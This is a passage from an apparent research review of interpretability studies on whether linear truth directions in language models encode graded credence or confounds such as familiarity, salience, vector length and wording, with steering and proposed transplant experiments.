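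The answers were much less reliable. Under strict marking, the smallest model answered correctly in all five attempts for 0 of the 42 famous athletes, and the larger models for 2, 10 and 19. More lenient marking raised the four counts to 6, 16, 24 and 33, but the smallest model still recognised far more athletes than it could describe. Among the famous athletes alone, correct answers were harder to separate from wrong ones, and the results were inconsistent. The highest AUROC was 0.93, in the largest model.

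Familiarity is also graded in some models. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), Brzezinka sorted 1,200 real Polish people and cities into ten groups by Wikipedia page views, added 240 invented names, and trained a probe to separate the three most popular groups from the invented names. In models trained extensively on Polish text, the probe's scores for the real names rose with page views, with average rank correlations between 0.28 and 0.57. In Gemma-4 and Qwen3, the correlations were at most 0.11, although the probe still separated real names from invented ones.

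Training a probe on two extremes doesn't determine whether the cases between them will spread out. Further training on Polish text, with the same architecture, raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another.

A truth projection that picked up graded familiarity would look a lot like a measure of confidence, because accuracy can rise with popularity. In the 11-billion-parameter Bielik model, the share of correct answers rose from 6% in the least popular group to 68% in the most popular. Familiarity can also affect whether a model answers at all. Pushing Gemma-4-12B's activations along the familiarity direction could raise its refusals about well-known names from 24% to 100%, or lower its refusals about unknown names from 73% to 0%. A model's willingness to answer can therefore depend on familiarity as well as on its confidence in a particular fact.

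### Recall and confident mistakes

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether its answer is true. For example, a model may correctly complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago" and wrongly give the same answer for "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Both answers draw on a learned association. If the model completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", it is probably guessing.

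Cheang and colleagues sorted such mistakes by blocking attention from later tokens to the subject's name. They classed a mistake as associated with the subject if this changed the model's output probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer. LLaMA-3-8B made 1,406 associated mistakes and 7,381 unassociated ones. The table shows how well three measures distinguished each type from correct answers.

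| Measure, in LLaMA-3-8B | AUROC for unassociated mistakes | AUROC for associated mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The probe worked well only where page views alone worked nearly as well. This is a serious problem for detecting errors, and it shows that a test set full of obscure subjects can make a familiarity probe look like a truth probe. The contrast between the two types of mistake is partly a result of how Cheang and colleagues sorted them, which was by how much the model relied on the subject. However, directly altering the subject's activations, which was not part of the sorting, gave the same pattern.

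The results are weaker evidence against graded credence. If a model is confident that Obama was born in Chicago, a credence axis should place that claim among the truths. The model's output probabilities were concentrated on a few answers for correct completions and associated mistakes, but spread widely for unassociated mistakes. Confidence and familiarity therefore varied together across the three groups, so the comparison cannot separate them. The probes also used activations from before the answer, whereas a truth probe uses activations from a complete statement.

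Familiarity with a subject also differs from how often the model has read a particular fact. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied relations such as which instrument a musician plays. For each relation, they approximated the model's recall by a linear formula, o ≈ Ws + b, where s is the subject's activation in a middle layer and o is the final activation from which the model predicts the answer. They then tested how often an edit based on this formula could change the model's answer to another subject's, such as from "trumpet" to "guitar" for Miles Davis.

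The success rate correlated more strongly with how often a relation's subjects and answers appeared together in training (0.82) than with the frequency of the subjects (0.66) or the answers (0.59) alone. In OLMo-7B, the edits worked almost perfectly once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average, even early in training. The smaller OLMo-1B needed about 4,000.

These formulas are not truth directions, but if a model judges a statement by comparing it with a recalled fact, facts that appear often in training may get clearer positions along the truth direction. Researchers should not simply subtract this effect, because repetition in training is also evidence. A thousand texts that connect Miles Davis with the trumpet are a good reason to believe he played it. It is better to control for how often the subject appears than for how often the fact appears.

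### When one direction misses part of the signal

Vicidomini asked how much of the information about truth lies along a single direction, using pairs of statements such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Vicidomini subtracted one activation from the other in each pair and took the direction along which these differences were largest overall. For 45 pairs of common facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, this direction had an AUROC of 0.938, compared with 0.989 for a logistic regression probe on the full activation. For 250 pairs from CounterFact, the direction had an AUROC of 0.792 and the probe 0.854. The model correctly completed only 32% of a sample of 200 CounterFact prompts.

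Separation along the single direction increased with knowledge across five Qwen models. The AUROC rose from 0.705 in the model that completed 28% of the sampled facts to 0.844 in the one that completed 40%. This increase is expected if position encodes graded credence, since a model should place claims it is unsure about closer to the middle, but it is also expected if distance tracks familiarity.

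Vicidomini proposes that a model also spreads information about truth over more directions when it has less knowledge. The evidence is mixed. If the proposal is right, the gap between the single direction and the full probe should shrink within each model family as knowledge increases. In the Granite family, however, the gap grew slightly, from 0.144 to 0.150, while the share of known facts rose from 26% to 34%. In Gemma-2-2B, the share of known facts was slightly lower for the chat version than for the base version, but the gap was 0.007 for the chat version and 0.098 for the base version.

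If the proposal is right for some models, an obscure fact could lie near the midpoint even when the model is not in doubt about it, because much of the information about its truth is in other directions. To check this, researchers could test whether a probe on the full activation correctly classifies statements near the midpoint, and whether the model answers consistently when asked about them.

### Salience and unusual wording

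Salience is how strongly a feature stands out in the activations. Methods that search for truth without labels are especially likely to find a salient feature instead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, using film reviews and Chinchilla-70B. They ended each prompt with a random word, either "Banana" or "Shed", and applied CCS and two other unsupervised methods. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance (50%). The other two methods mostly separated the prompts by their last word, and CCS did so in many of its runs.

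A more realistic version included a statement that a character named Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The methods learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues also proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can achieve the best possible CCS loss, so the loss alone cannot distinguish truth from other such features. Vicidomini's method had a similar problem when applied to affirmative and negated pairs together. Its leading direction had a cosine of 0.959 with the polarity direction but only 0.157 with the general truth direction.

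Labels reduce this risk but do not remove it. A salient feature still moves a statement's projection onto the truth direction unless the feature's direction is perpendicular to it. If the cosine between the two directions is 0.3, a shift of 10 along the salient feature moves the statement by 3 along the truth direction, even though the evidence has not changed. Researchers could test for this by adding an irrelevant opinion to some statements at random and checking whether their projections move.

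Unusual wording can also affect the separation. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) rewrote statements with typos, extra punctuation, odd word order and negation, and translated them into French and Spanish. They measured how unusual the new versions were by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

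Haller and colleagues trained new probes for each rewritten dataset, so a decline could not come from applying an old probe to unfamiliar text. In Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original version of a set of simple statements, but the separation between true and false statements weakened as perplexity rose. It also weakened for exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form.

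A lower AUROC for unusually worded statements can mean that the true and false averages have moved closer together or that statements scatter more widely around them. For two equally wide bell curves, halving the distance between the averages or doubling the scatter would each lower the AUROC from 0.96 to about 0.80. Only the first change would suggest that unusual wording pulls statements towards the midpoint, so the drop alone doesn't establish that position depends on how familiar the wording is.

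The model's confidence in a claim may also fall when the wording is harder for it to process. When the model was asked about each statement, the probability it gave to "true" became a poorer guide even faster than the probe did (slopes of −0.64 and −0.43), so part of the decline could reflect a real loss of confidence. A cleaner test would use rewordings that leave the model's answer probabilities unchanged and check whether the projections also stay the same.

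### Vector length

The projection of an activation x onto a direction, measured from the origin instead of the midpoint, is

‖x‖ cos φ

where φ is the angle between them. If two vectors have lengths of 50 and 100 and both have a cosine of 0.1 with the truth direction, their projections are 5 and 10. Measuring from the midpoint subtracts the same constant from both. With a midpoint at 7.5, they land at −2.5 and 2.5, on opposite sides, although they point in exactly the same direction. Layer normalisation would make them identical before the next part of the model read them.

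Familiarity could also affect position through vector length. In LLaMA-3-8B, Cheang and colleagues found that the activations at the subject's name were about 5% shorter in the middle layers for unassociated mistakes than for correct answers. For associated mistakes, which mostly concern popular subjects, the lengths were nearly the same as for correct answers.

A 5% difference in vector length matters if the true and false groups are far from the origin compared with the distance between them. Suppose the true group averages 42 along the truth direction and the false group averages 38. Shortening a typical true statement's vector by 5% moves it from 42 to 39.9, just past the midpoint. However, Cheang and colleagues measured length at the subject's name, while truth probes usually read the end of the statement, where the difference could be larger or smaller.

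Vicidomini tested whether a few long vectors determine the truth direction by rescaling all the pair differences to the same length. In four models, the cosine between the new and old directions was between 0.966 and 0.984, and the AUROC changed by at most 0.016. The direction is therefore robust to length, at least in those models. This does not show that an individual statement's position along the direction is also robust to length, because longer vectors still have larger projections onto a fixed direction.

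To control for vector length, researchers can rescale every activation to the same length, recompute the averages, and check whether the statements keep their order. They should report results with and without rescaling, because length is not always a confound. In the toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues, for instance, normalisation turns a difference in length into the truth direction.

### Comparing a statement with its negation

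Pairing each statement with its negation can remove several of these influences at once. The word "not" may shift the activations of all negated statements in the same way, so the affirmative and negated sets need to be centred separately, by subtracting each set's average activation from every activation in that set. Half the statements in each set should be true, because otherwise the average, and therefore the zero point, moves towards whichever group is larger, the true statements or the false ones.

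Suppose that "Lyon is in France" then has a projection of 3 and "Lyon is not in France" has a projection of −1. Half the difference between them is the truth-like part, and half their sum is the shared part:

truth-like part = [3 − (−1)] / 2 = 2

shared part = [3 + (−1)] / 2 = 1

The original projections are 1 + 2 and 1 − 2. The shared part, 1, contains anything that shifts both projections equally, such as the name "Lyon" or the association between Lyon and France. In the formula based on Bürger and colleagues, the statement contributes t_G + t_P and its negation contributes −t_G + t_P. Subtracting one from the other cancels the polarity part, t_P, even if the probe's direction came only from affirmative statements.

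This doesn't remove an influence that stretches both ends of the axis. The table compares an added shift with a stretch, using a claim whose undistorted projections are 2 and −2.

| Influence on the claim | Statement | Negation | Truth-like part | Shared part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Adds 1 to both | 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Multiplies both by 1.5 | 3 | −3 | 3 | 0 |

If familiarity multiplies projections, a claim about a famous city will have a larger truth-like part than an equally certain claim about an obscure city. The shared part is zero in both cases, so we can't detect the distortion from the pair.

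Farquhar and colleagues' experiment with random words shows that other influences can survive in a similar way. They also centred the two versions of each question separately, yet CCS still distinguished "Banana" from "Shed". CCS needs the two versions' scores to sum to about 1, so a word that shifted both versions equally could not have satisfied it. The model must have combined the word with the proposed answer, so that the word shifted the two versions in opposite directions.

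A model may process "not" less reliably than the rest of the sentence, so projections of 3 and −1 could reflect confidence in the statement and poor processing of its negation. Also, the truth-like parts of a statement and its negation are exact opposites by definition. Scores calculated from them always sum to 1, so that kind of coherence is no longer evidence of credence.

### Crossing familiarity with certainty

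To detect stretching, researchers need claims whose familiarity and certainty vary independently. Most existing comparisons leave out half of the combinations. In Cheang and colleagues' study, correct answers and associated mistakes are mostly confident answers about familiar subjects, while unassociated mistakes are mostly uncertain answers about unfamiliar subjects. Dies and colleagues vary familiarity by comparing well-known fictional places, such as Bikini Bottom, with newly made-up ones, but they do not vary certainty separately.

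A two-by-two design would add uncertain claims about familiar subjects and certain claims about unfamiliar ones. The sentences should be as similar as possible, because unusual wording can weaken the separation. For example, if a person has received letters, the number of letters is certainly whole, but probably nobody knows whether it is even. Replacing "whole" with "even" therefore changes the claim's certainty, and changing the person's name changes its familiarity.

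The table gives the truth-like part that each hypothesis predicts, with illustrative numbers. The last column is the mixed case that the negation control cannot detect.

| Claim | Graded credence | Two clusters | Distance tracks familiarity | Familiarity stretches credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and certain: "Barack Obama has received a whole number of letters" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Unfamiliar and certain: "Brenda Johnston has received a whole number of letters" | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
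| Familiar and uncertain: "Barack Obama has received an even number of letters" | 0 | 4 or −4 | 4 or −4 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar and uncertain: "Brenda Johnston has received an even number of letters" | 0 | 4 or −4 | 1 or −1 | 0 |

If distance along the direction tracks graded credence, it should differ between the certain and uncertain claims but not between the names. If it tracks familiarity, the reverse should hold. In the mixed case, where familiarity stretches a distance set by credence, the name should matter only for the certain claims, because the uncertain claims sit at zero and stretching doesn't move them. The ratio of the two certain claims' projections then gives the size of the stretch. If that ratio is 2, for example, researchers should double the projections for the unfamiliar name before comparing them with those for the familiar one.

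Vector length would produce the familiarity pattern if famous names lead to longer activation vectors at the end of the sentence. If length is the only cause, rescaling the vectors to equal length should remove the pattern. Famous names may also be more salient, which would look like familiarity too, so the design should include obscure names that the surrounding text makes prominent. Text probability should mostly end up in the shared part, and researchers can test for any remaining effect by comparing wordings that differ in probability but not in meaning.

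A real test would need many names and many kinds of claim, with results for each sentence instead of averages. Researchers would also have to ask the model about every claim, to confirm that it accepts the "whole number" sentences with equal confidence for both names and doesn't consistently favor "even" or "odd".

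## What happens when the evidence or the activation is changed by degrees

Two different claims always differ in something besides certainty, so researchers can keep the claim fixed and change either the evidence for it in the prompt or the activation itself. If position along the truth direction encodes credence, weak evidence should move the claim a little and strong evidence should move it further. Moving the activation to the middle of the direction should also produce hesitant answers.

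### Adding a premise before a claim

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured how a claim's probe score changes when a related statement comes before it. One of their datasets describes pictures the model cannot see. A typical prompt labels the description "Four children are playing in some water" correct or incorrect, then adds the claim that the children are wet. The other uses school science questions, with relevant facts as premises and a proposed answer as the claim.

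Some of the probes were trained only on claims without a premise, so they test whether an ordinary truth direction responds to context. The table gives average scores for two of these probes in Llama-2-7B.

| Premise before the claim | Science, logistic regression | Science, difference of means | Pictures, logistic regression | Pictures, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim, called correct | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
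| Supports the claim, called incorrect | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Contradicts the claim, called incorrect | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Contradicts the claim, called correct | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.39 |

Premises that the prompt called correct moved claims to the expected side. Calling the same premise incorrect removed most of its effect on the science questions but none on the pictures, even though someone who learns that "Four children are playing in some water" is a wrong description has less reason to think the children are wet. For the pictures, position seems to depend on the premise's content, perhaps through the association between water and wetness, rather than on whether the prompt calls the premise correct.

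Meaningless premises also moved the scores. For probes trained without premises, a string of random characters typically changed a claim's score by 0.7 to 1.0 times as much as the real premise did. These changes can go in either direction, so they may not shift scores towards truth overall, but they could easily hide the effect of weak evidence. Training the probes on claims with premises lowered the ratio to about 0.4–0.6.

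These group averages could come from intermediate scores or from a mixture of high and low ones. On the science questions, some of the gap between 0.78 and 0.24 may come from what the model learned in training, because the supported claims are the right answers and the contradicted ones are wrong.

In Llama-2-13B, Schouten and colleagues also pushed affirmed premises along the truth direction towards the false side, by the full distance between the true and false averages, then scored the claim along the same direction. Supported claims scored as less true and contradicted claims as more true, by about ten percentage points at most. The premise's position therefore affects the claim's position. The effect is modest for such a large push, so much of the premise's influence probably reaches the claim by another route, such as directly from the premise's words.

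### Evidence that comes in steps

Every premise in these experiments either supports or contradicts the claim, and the premises aren't graded by strength. The results show that evidence can move a claim to the other side, but not whether stronger evidence moves it further.

One way to vary the strength of the evidence would be to change the number of witnesses. Suppose a prompt says that a claim starts at even odds and each witness is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Each witness who supports the claim then multiplies its odds by four, which adds 1.39 to the log odds. In the table, the position after one witness is set to 1 for both graded codes.

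| Witnesses for the claim | Credence | Position, log-odds code | Position, probability code | Two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | In either cluster |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | In either cluster |
| 2 | 0.94 | 2 | 1.47 | Probably in the true cluster |
| 3 | 0.985 | 3 | 1.62 | In the true cluster |
| 4 | 0.996 | 4 | 1.65 | In the true cluster |

Conflicting testimony would be a useful control. Two witnesses for the claim and two against it should leave the credence at 0.5, so if distance tracks confidence, the claim should stay where it was with no witnesses. If distance tracks salience instead, four witnesses talking about the claim could move it outwards. As in the test with men's heights, each wording would need its own plot.

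### How context turns the direction

A probe trained without context can also give a wrong reading for a claim because context changes the direction that separates true from false. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, studied this in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, they told the model to support or refute it, with and without a relevant text. They recorded the activation just before the model began its reply, and subtracted the activation for the false reply from that for the true reply. They call this difference a truth vector, and compared its angle and length with and without the text.

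The two vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers and became more similar in the middle layers. After that, the angle stayed level or grew again. It never reached zero. Context also tended to lengthen the vector. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the average relative size was between 1.01 and 1.34, depending on the dataset, while in Mistral-Nemo-12B it was between 0.85 and 1.18. (The formula squares both lengths, so 1.34 would correspond to a vector about 16% longer.)

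The vector from false to true statements can grow longer while the gap along its original direction shrinks. If context makes the vector 16% longer but turns it by 60 degrees, its component along the original direction is 1.16 × cos 60° = 0.58 times the original length. A probe fitted without context would then show a smaller gap between true and false statements, even though they had moved farther apart.

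In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, context that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than irrelevant or random context did. Context that agreed with the model's knowledge turned the vector between 10 degrees less and 2 degrees more than irrelevant or random context did, but lengthened it more. In the two smaller models, relevant context usually differed from random context in its effect on the vector's length but not on its angle. There were exceptions. For one legal dataset, for example, random characters turned Llama's vector 10 degrees further than the relevant context did.

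Contradiction and agreement are evidence that differs in kind, not strength, so these results do not show a graded response either. The two measures are also less specific to truth than the name "truth vector" implies. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a statement reverses both of its vectors, which leaves the angle between them and the ratio of their lengths unchanged. Adarsh and colleagues therefore measured how context changes the difference between preparing to support a statement and preparing to refute it, whichever reply is true. The angle correlated only weakly with changes in the models' output probabilities. The length ratio correlated with those changes at 0.6 to 0.8 in the middle layers for some datasets, but not consistently.

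### Pushing a statement to the other side

Steering bypasses the evidence and changes the activation directly. Marks and Tegmark showed LLaMA-2 models two Spanish translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third to judge. They added a probe's direction to the activations at the end of the third claim. The direction was scaled so that adding it once to the average activation for false statements gave the same probe output as the average activation for true ones. To test the shift from true to false, they subtracted it.

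The steering score divides the change that steering causes in P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) by the gap between true and false statements without steering. If false statements average −0.8 and true ones +0.8, and steering raises the false ones to +0.4, the score is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75.

In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference-of-means direction from city statements scored 0.77 for making the model treat false statements as true and 0.90 for the reverse. The logistic regression direction from the same statements scored only 0.13 and 0.19, although the two probes classified the Spanish translations with similar accuracy. A direction can therefore separate true statements from false ones well but have little influence on the model's answer. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the difference between the two directions mostly disappeared, with scores of 0.58 and 0.89 for difference of means and 0.55 and 0.99 for logistic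 regression.

These experiments changed the activation only at full strength, so they test whether answers switch between true and false. A score of 0.75 could mean either that every answer moved three quarters of the way or that three quarters of the answers switched completely.

Adarsh and colleagues tried several steering strengths, but reported the combination of layer and strength that switched the most answers. In three of their models, at least 98% of answers switched in all but one setting. In Qwen3-4B, the share ranged from 11% to 100%. These percentages don't show how the model behaves as steering gets stronger but before the answer switches.

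### Steering with two doses

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* compared two intervention sizes, equal to one and three standard deviations of each probe's scores. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad intervened before the statement was complete, for example at the end of "The city of Riga is in". They shifted the activation in both directions and recorded the log probability of the correct ending, "Latvia", and of a random ending of the same length.

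The effect specific to the correct ending is the change in its log probability from a negative push to a positive one, minus the same change for a random ending. If the correct ending's log probability is 0.8 higher after the positive push and the random ending's is 0.3 higher, the specific effect is 0.5. The table gives the normalised effect, which is the size of the specific effect divided by the fitted model's residual scatter, pooled over 48 combinations of model and dataset.

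| Direction | Effect at 1 standard deviation | Effect at 3 standard deviations | Combinations with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is true", from the three-class probe | 0.350 | 0.439 | 33, then 41 |
| Truth, from the probe that also models negation | 0.329 | 0.411 | 32, then 40 |
| "Is true", from a last-token support vector machine | 0.253 | 0.334 | 28, then 34 |
| Difference of means | 0.068 | 0.155 | 7, then 24 |

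The larger dose had a larger effect for every direction, but tripling the dose raised the three-class probe's normalised effect by only 25%. The model's response may have grown by more than that, because the scatter used to normalise the effect may also grow with the dose. If the specific effect and the scatter both tripled, the normalised effect would stay the same.

Layer normalisation is another reason for diminishing returns. If an activation has no component along the truth direction and a length of 10 in other directions, adding a dose d along the truth direction gives it a component of d/√(d² + 100) after normalisation to length 1. A dose of 10 gives 0.71 and a dose of 30 gives 0.95, so tripling the dose increases the component by only about a third.

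The normalised effect also ignores sign, so a direction that made correct endings less probable would count as much as one that made them more probable. The activation is shifted before "Latvia", when there is not yet a complete claim to assign a credence to. The experiment tests whether the direction influences the choice of a correct ending, which is evidence about whether the model uses the direction but only indirect evidence about credence. These effects are on a different scale from Marks and Tegmark's scores, so 0.439 cannot be compared directly with 0.85.

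### Several directions that change the answer

More than one direction may determine a model's answer. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) searched for sets of up to five perpendicular directions that each control whether a model accepts a factual statement. The cone is the set of all combinations of these directions with non-negative weights.

Their search rewarded directions that made the model answer "Yes" to false statements when added, and "No" to true statements when removed. It also penalised changes to replies to unrelated instructions. To test a cone, they drew 64 random combinations from it and counted how often removing one made a truthful answer untruthful. In Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B, this rate averaged at least 91%, however many dimensions the cone had. In Gemma-2-2B, it was 100% for one or two dimensions but fell to 27% for five.

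In Gemma-2-9B, the first direction of each cone had a cosine of only 0.12 to 0.23 with the difference-of-means direction. The cosines for the other directions were below 10⁻⁸ in magnitude. Two random directions in this model's 3,584-dimensional space would typically have a cosine of about 0.017, so the search procedure probably forced the other directions to be perpendicular to the difference of means. The near-zero cosines are therefore not evidence of how the model organises truth, but the switching rates still show that directions far from the difference of means can change the answer.

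It is less clear that all these directions represent truth. In the experiment, accepting a statement always meant answering "Yes", so a direction that only favoured "Yes" would satisfy both main goals of the search. Asking the model whether a statement is false would distinguish a truth direction from one that favours "Yes", because a truth direction should then make "No" more likely.

### Why a smooth dose response is weak evidence

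Yu and colleagues define a truth direction partly by monotone scaling, meaning that larger doses of the vector should change more answers. They report switching rates instead of a dose curve, but even a smooth curve would not be evidence for graded confidence. A model's output probabilities are a continuous function of its activations, so they vary smoothly when any relevant vector is added in small steps.

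Suppose the log odds of answering TRUE equal the projection onto the truth direction, true statements lie at +4 and false ones at −4, and no natural statement lies between them. Adding the direction to a false statement in quarter steps gives these results.

| Share of the full dose | Projection | Probability of TRUE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.02 |
| 1/4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3/4 | 2 | 0.88 |
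| 1 | 4 | 0.98 |

At half the full steering strength, the model's answer looks undecided, but no input statement would put the model in that state. The direction that Marks and Tegmark trained on text probability, or one that favours "Yes", could produce the same kind of curve. Averaging over statements can also hide abrupt switches on individual statements.

The shape of the curve for a single statement is more informative. If the log odds hardly changed near either cluster but changed steeply between them, later layers would be treating the positions as roughly two categories. A steady change across the whole range would show that later layers can respond to intermediate positions, but not that ordinary statements produce activations there.

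### Transplanting activations from uncertain statements

A better test takes intermediate positions from statements that are naturally uncertain. A donor prompt could describe an urn with 70 red balls and 30 blue ones, and then state "The ball will be red". A recipient prompt would contain the same sentence but mention only an urn of red and blue balls, without the numbers. If u is a vector of length 1 along the truth direction, m the midpoint, and t the donor's projection, the new recipient activation is

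x′ = x + [t − u · (x − m)] u

Transplanting the donor's position into the recipient leaves the rest of the recipient's activation unchanged. The prompt then continues with a request for an answer, a description in the model's own words, or a decision about a bet. The recipient prompt doesn't give the numbers, so the transplanted position is the only source of information about the chance of red.

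A bet that wins w or loses l breaks even when the probability of winning is l/(w + l). A bet that wins 2 or loses 3 therefore breaks even at 0.6, and one that wins 1 or loses 4 breaks even at 0.8. The table shows the results to expect if the donor encodes a credence of 0.7.

| Request | Position carries credence | Two clusters | Direction only favours "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the claim true?" | "Yes" with a probability near 0.7 | Near 0 or 1 in each trial | "Yes" becomes more likely |
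| "Is the claim false?" | "Yes" with a probability near 0.3 | Near 1 or 0 in each trial | "Yes" becomes more likely |
| Describe what will happen | "It will probably be red" | A flat assertion | Little change |
| Bets on red | Accepts at 60%, refuses at 80% | Accepts both or refuses both | Depends on how the bet is worded |

Repeating the test with 1, 30, 50 and 99 red balls would show whether all the responses move together. Donor prompts that involve the same chance but a different subject, such as a raffle in which 70 of 100 tickets are odd, should have the same effect. Shifts of equal size along random directions should have much less effect.

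If transplanting only the position along the truth direction doesn't change the answers, researchers could transplant the donor's whole activation. If only the whole transplant makes the answers intermediate, the model represents the uncertainty, but not along the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark transplanted whole activations when they swapped "Toronto" for "Chicago", but between a known truth and a known falsehood. The belief-state experiments on hidden Markov sequences came closer to the graded version, since they set activations to match intermediate beliefs and the predictions changed accordingly.

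### Whether bets and stated probabilities share one variable

The transplant test is useful only if answers, stated probabilities and bets are normally consistent with one another. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether they are, using only the models' outputs. They gave models 500 cases for each of three questions: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two experimental conditions had the higher average result.

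For each case they made 16 separate requests. One asked for a numerical probability, two asked for a rating, and 13 asked for decisions, some of them bets. They then assumed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all the responses to a case. Stated probabilities scatter around z, and the probability of choosing an action obeys

log odds of acting = a + b × (log odds of z)

where a and b depend on the request and b is positive. To test the model, they estimated z in new cases from some responses and predicted the others.

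In highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of responses correctly in about 80% to 95% of comparisons. For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other responses together. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement. This is good evidence that bets and stated probabilities in these models reflect one graded quantity.

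Less capable models were less consistent. They were often more likely to act as z increased, but the z at which they switched depended on the wording. For example, many required a higher z to accept a bet than to take an equivalent action under a stated probability threshold. In such a model, a transplant could change the underlying belief without making the bets match the stated probability exactly. Researchers should therefore first measure how each response varies with evidence in ordinary prompts.

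A shared variable in behaviour also may not correspond to a direction in the activations. All 16 requests repeat the facts of the case, so the model could form its belief anew each time. The belief can also differ between runs. When Smolin and Wilder let two models reason before stating a probability, differences in that reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variation within a case. Comparing projections with z therefore requires activations and responses from the same run.

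### Confidence signals that move apart

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) found that several signals of confidence can change in different directions during one conversation. Models answered short factual questions, and a user then asked again, agreed, or suggested a correct or wrong answer. Tran trained a linear probe to predict whether first answers were correct, then applied it unchanged to later answers. The table shows the average changes for 200 trivia questions in Qwen2.5-7B.

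| User's second message | Stated confidence | Likelihood of the answer | Frozen probe | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.007 |
| Suggests a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.258 |
| Suggests the correct answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | −0.003 |

Asking again provides no new evidence, but the probe score rose. It rose most, by 0.38, for answers that were wrong and stayed wrong. The rise was still 0.32 on questions the probe had not seen in training. Tran concludes that in this model the probe tracks whether an answer persists rather than whether it is true.

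Saturation may exaggerate the pattern. If repeating an answer moved every activation equally far, the scores of wrong answers would still rise more because they started lower. Probes trained on shuffled labels did not reproduce the rise in Qwen2.5-7B. This makes a general effect of repetition less likely, but such an effect could still exist if it happens to lie along the correctness direction.

On unseen questions, the result held for Llama-3-8B but not for four other models. The probe measures whether an answer is correct, using last-layer activations averaged over the answer, so its behaviour may not carry over to truth directions for complete statements.

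Tran did no steering but describes two studies that did. Kumaran found that steering Gemma models along a direction specific to stated confidence changed how often the models withheld an answer. Miao and Ungar used steering to bring stated confidence closer to their accuracy probe's estimates. Both studies show that researchers can shift a confidence signal, but neither shows that position along the truth direction, answers and bets shift with it.

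Tran's results are compatible with those of Smolin and Wilder, who mostly compared different cases at one moment and found the greatest consistency in stronger models. Signals that rank questions similarly at first can still respond differently to the next message. In Qwen2.5-7B, the likelihood, the probe and the probability of "true" all separated correct from incorrect first answers with an AUROC of about 0.85. After the user suggested a wrong answer, the AUROC was still 0.86 for the probability of "true" but had fallen to 0.63 for the likelihood and 0.65 for the probe.
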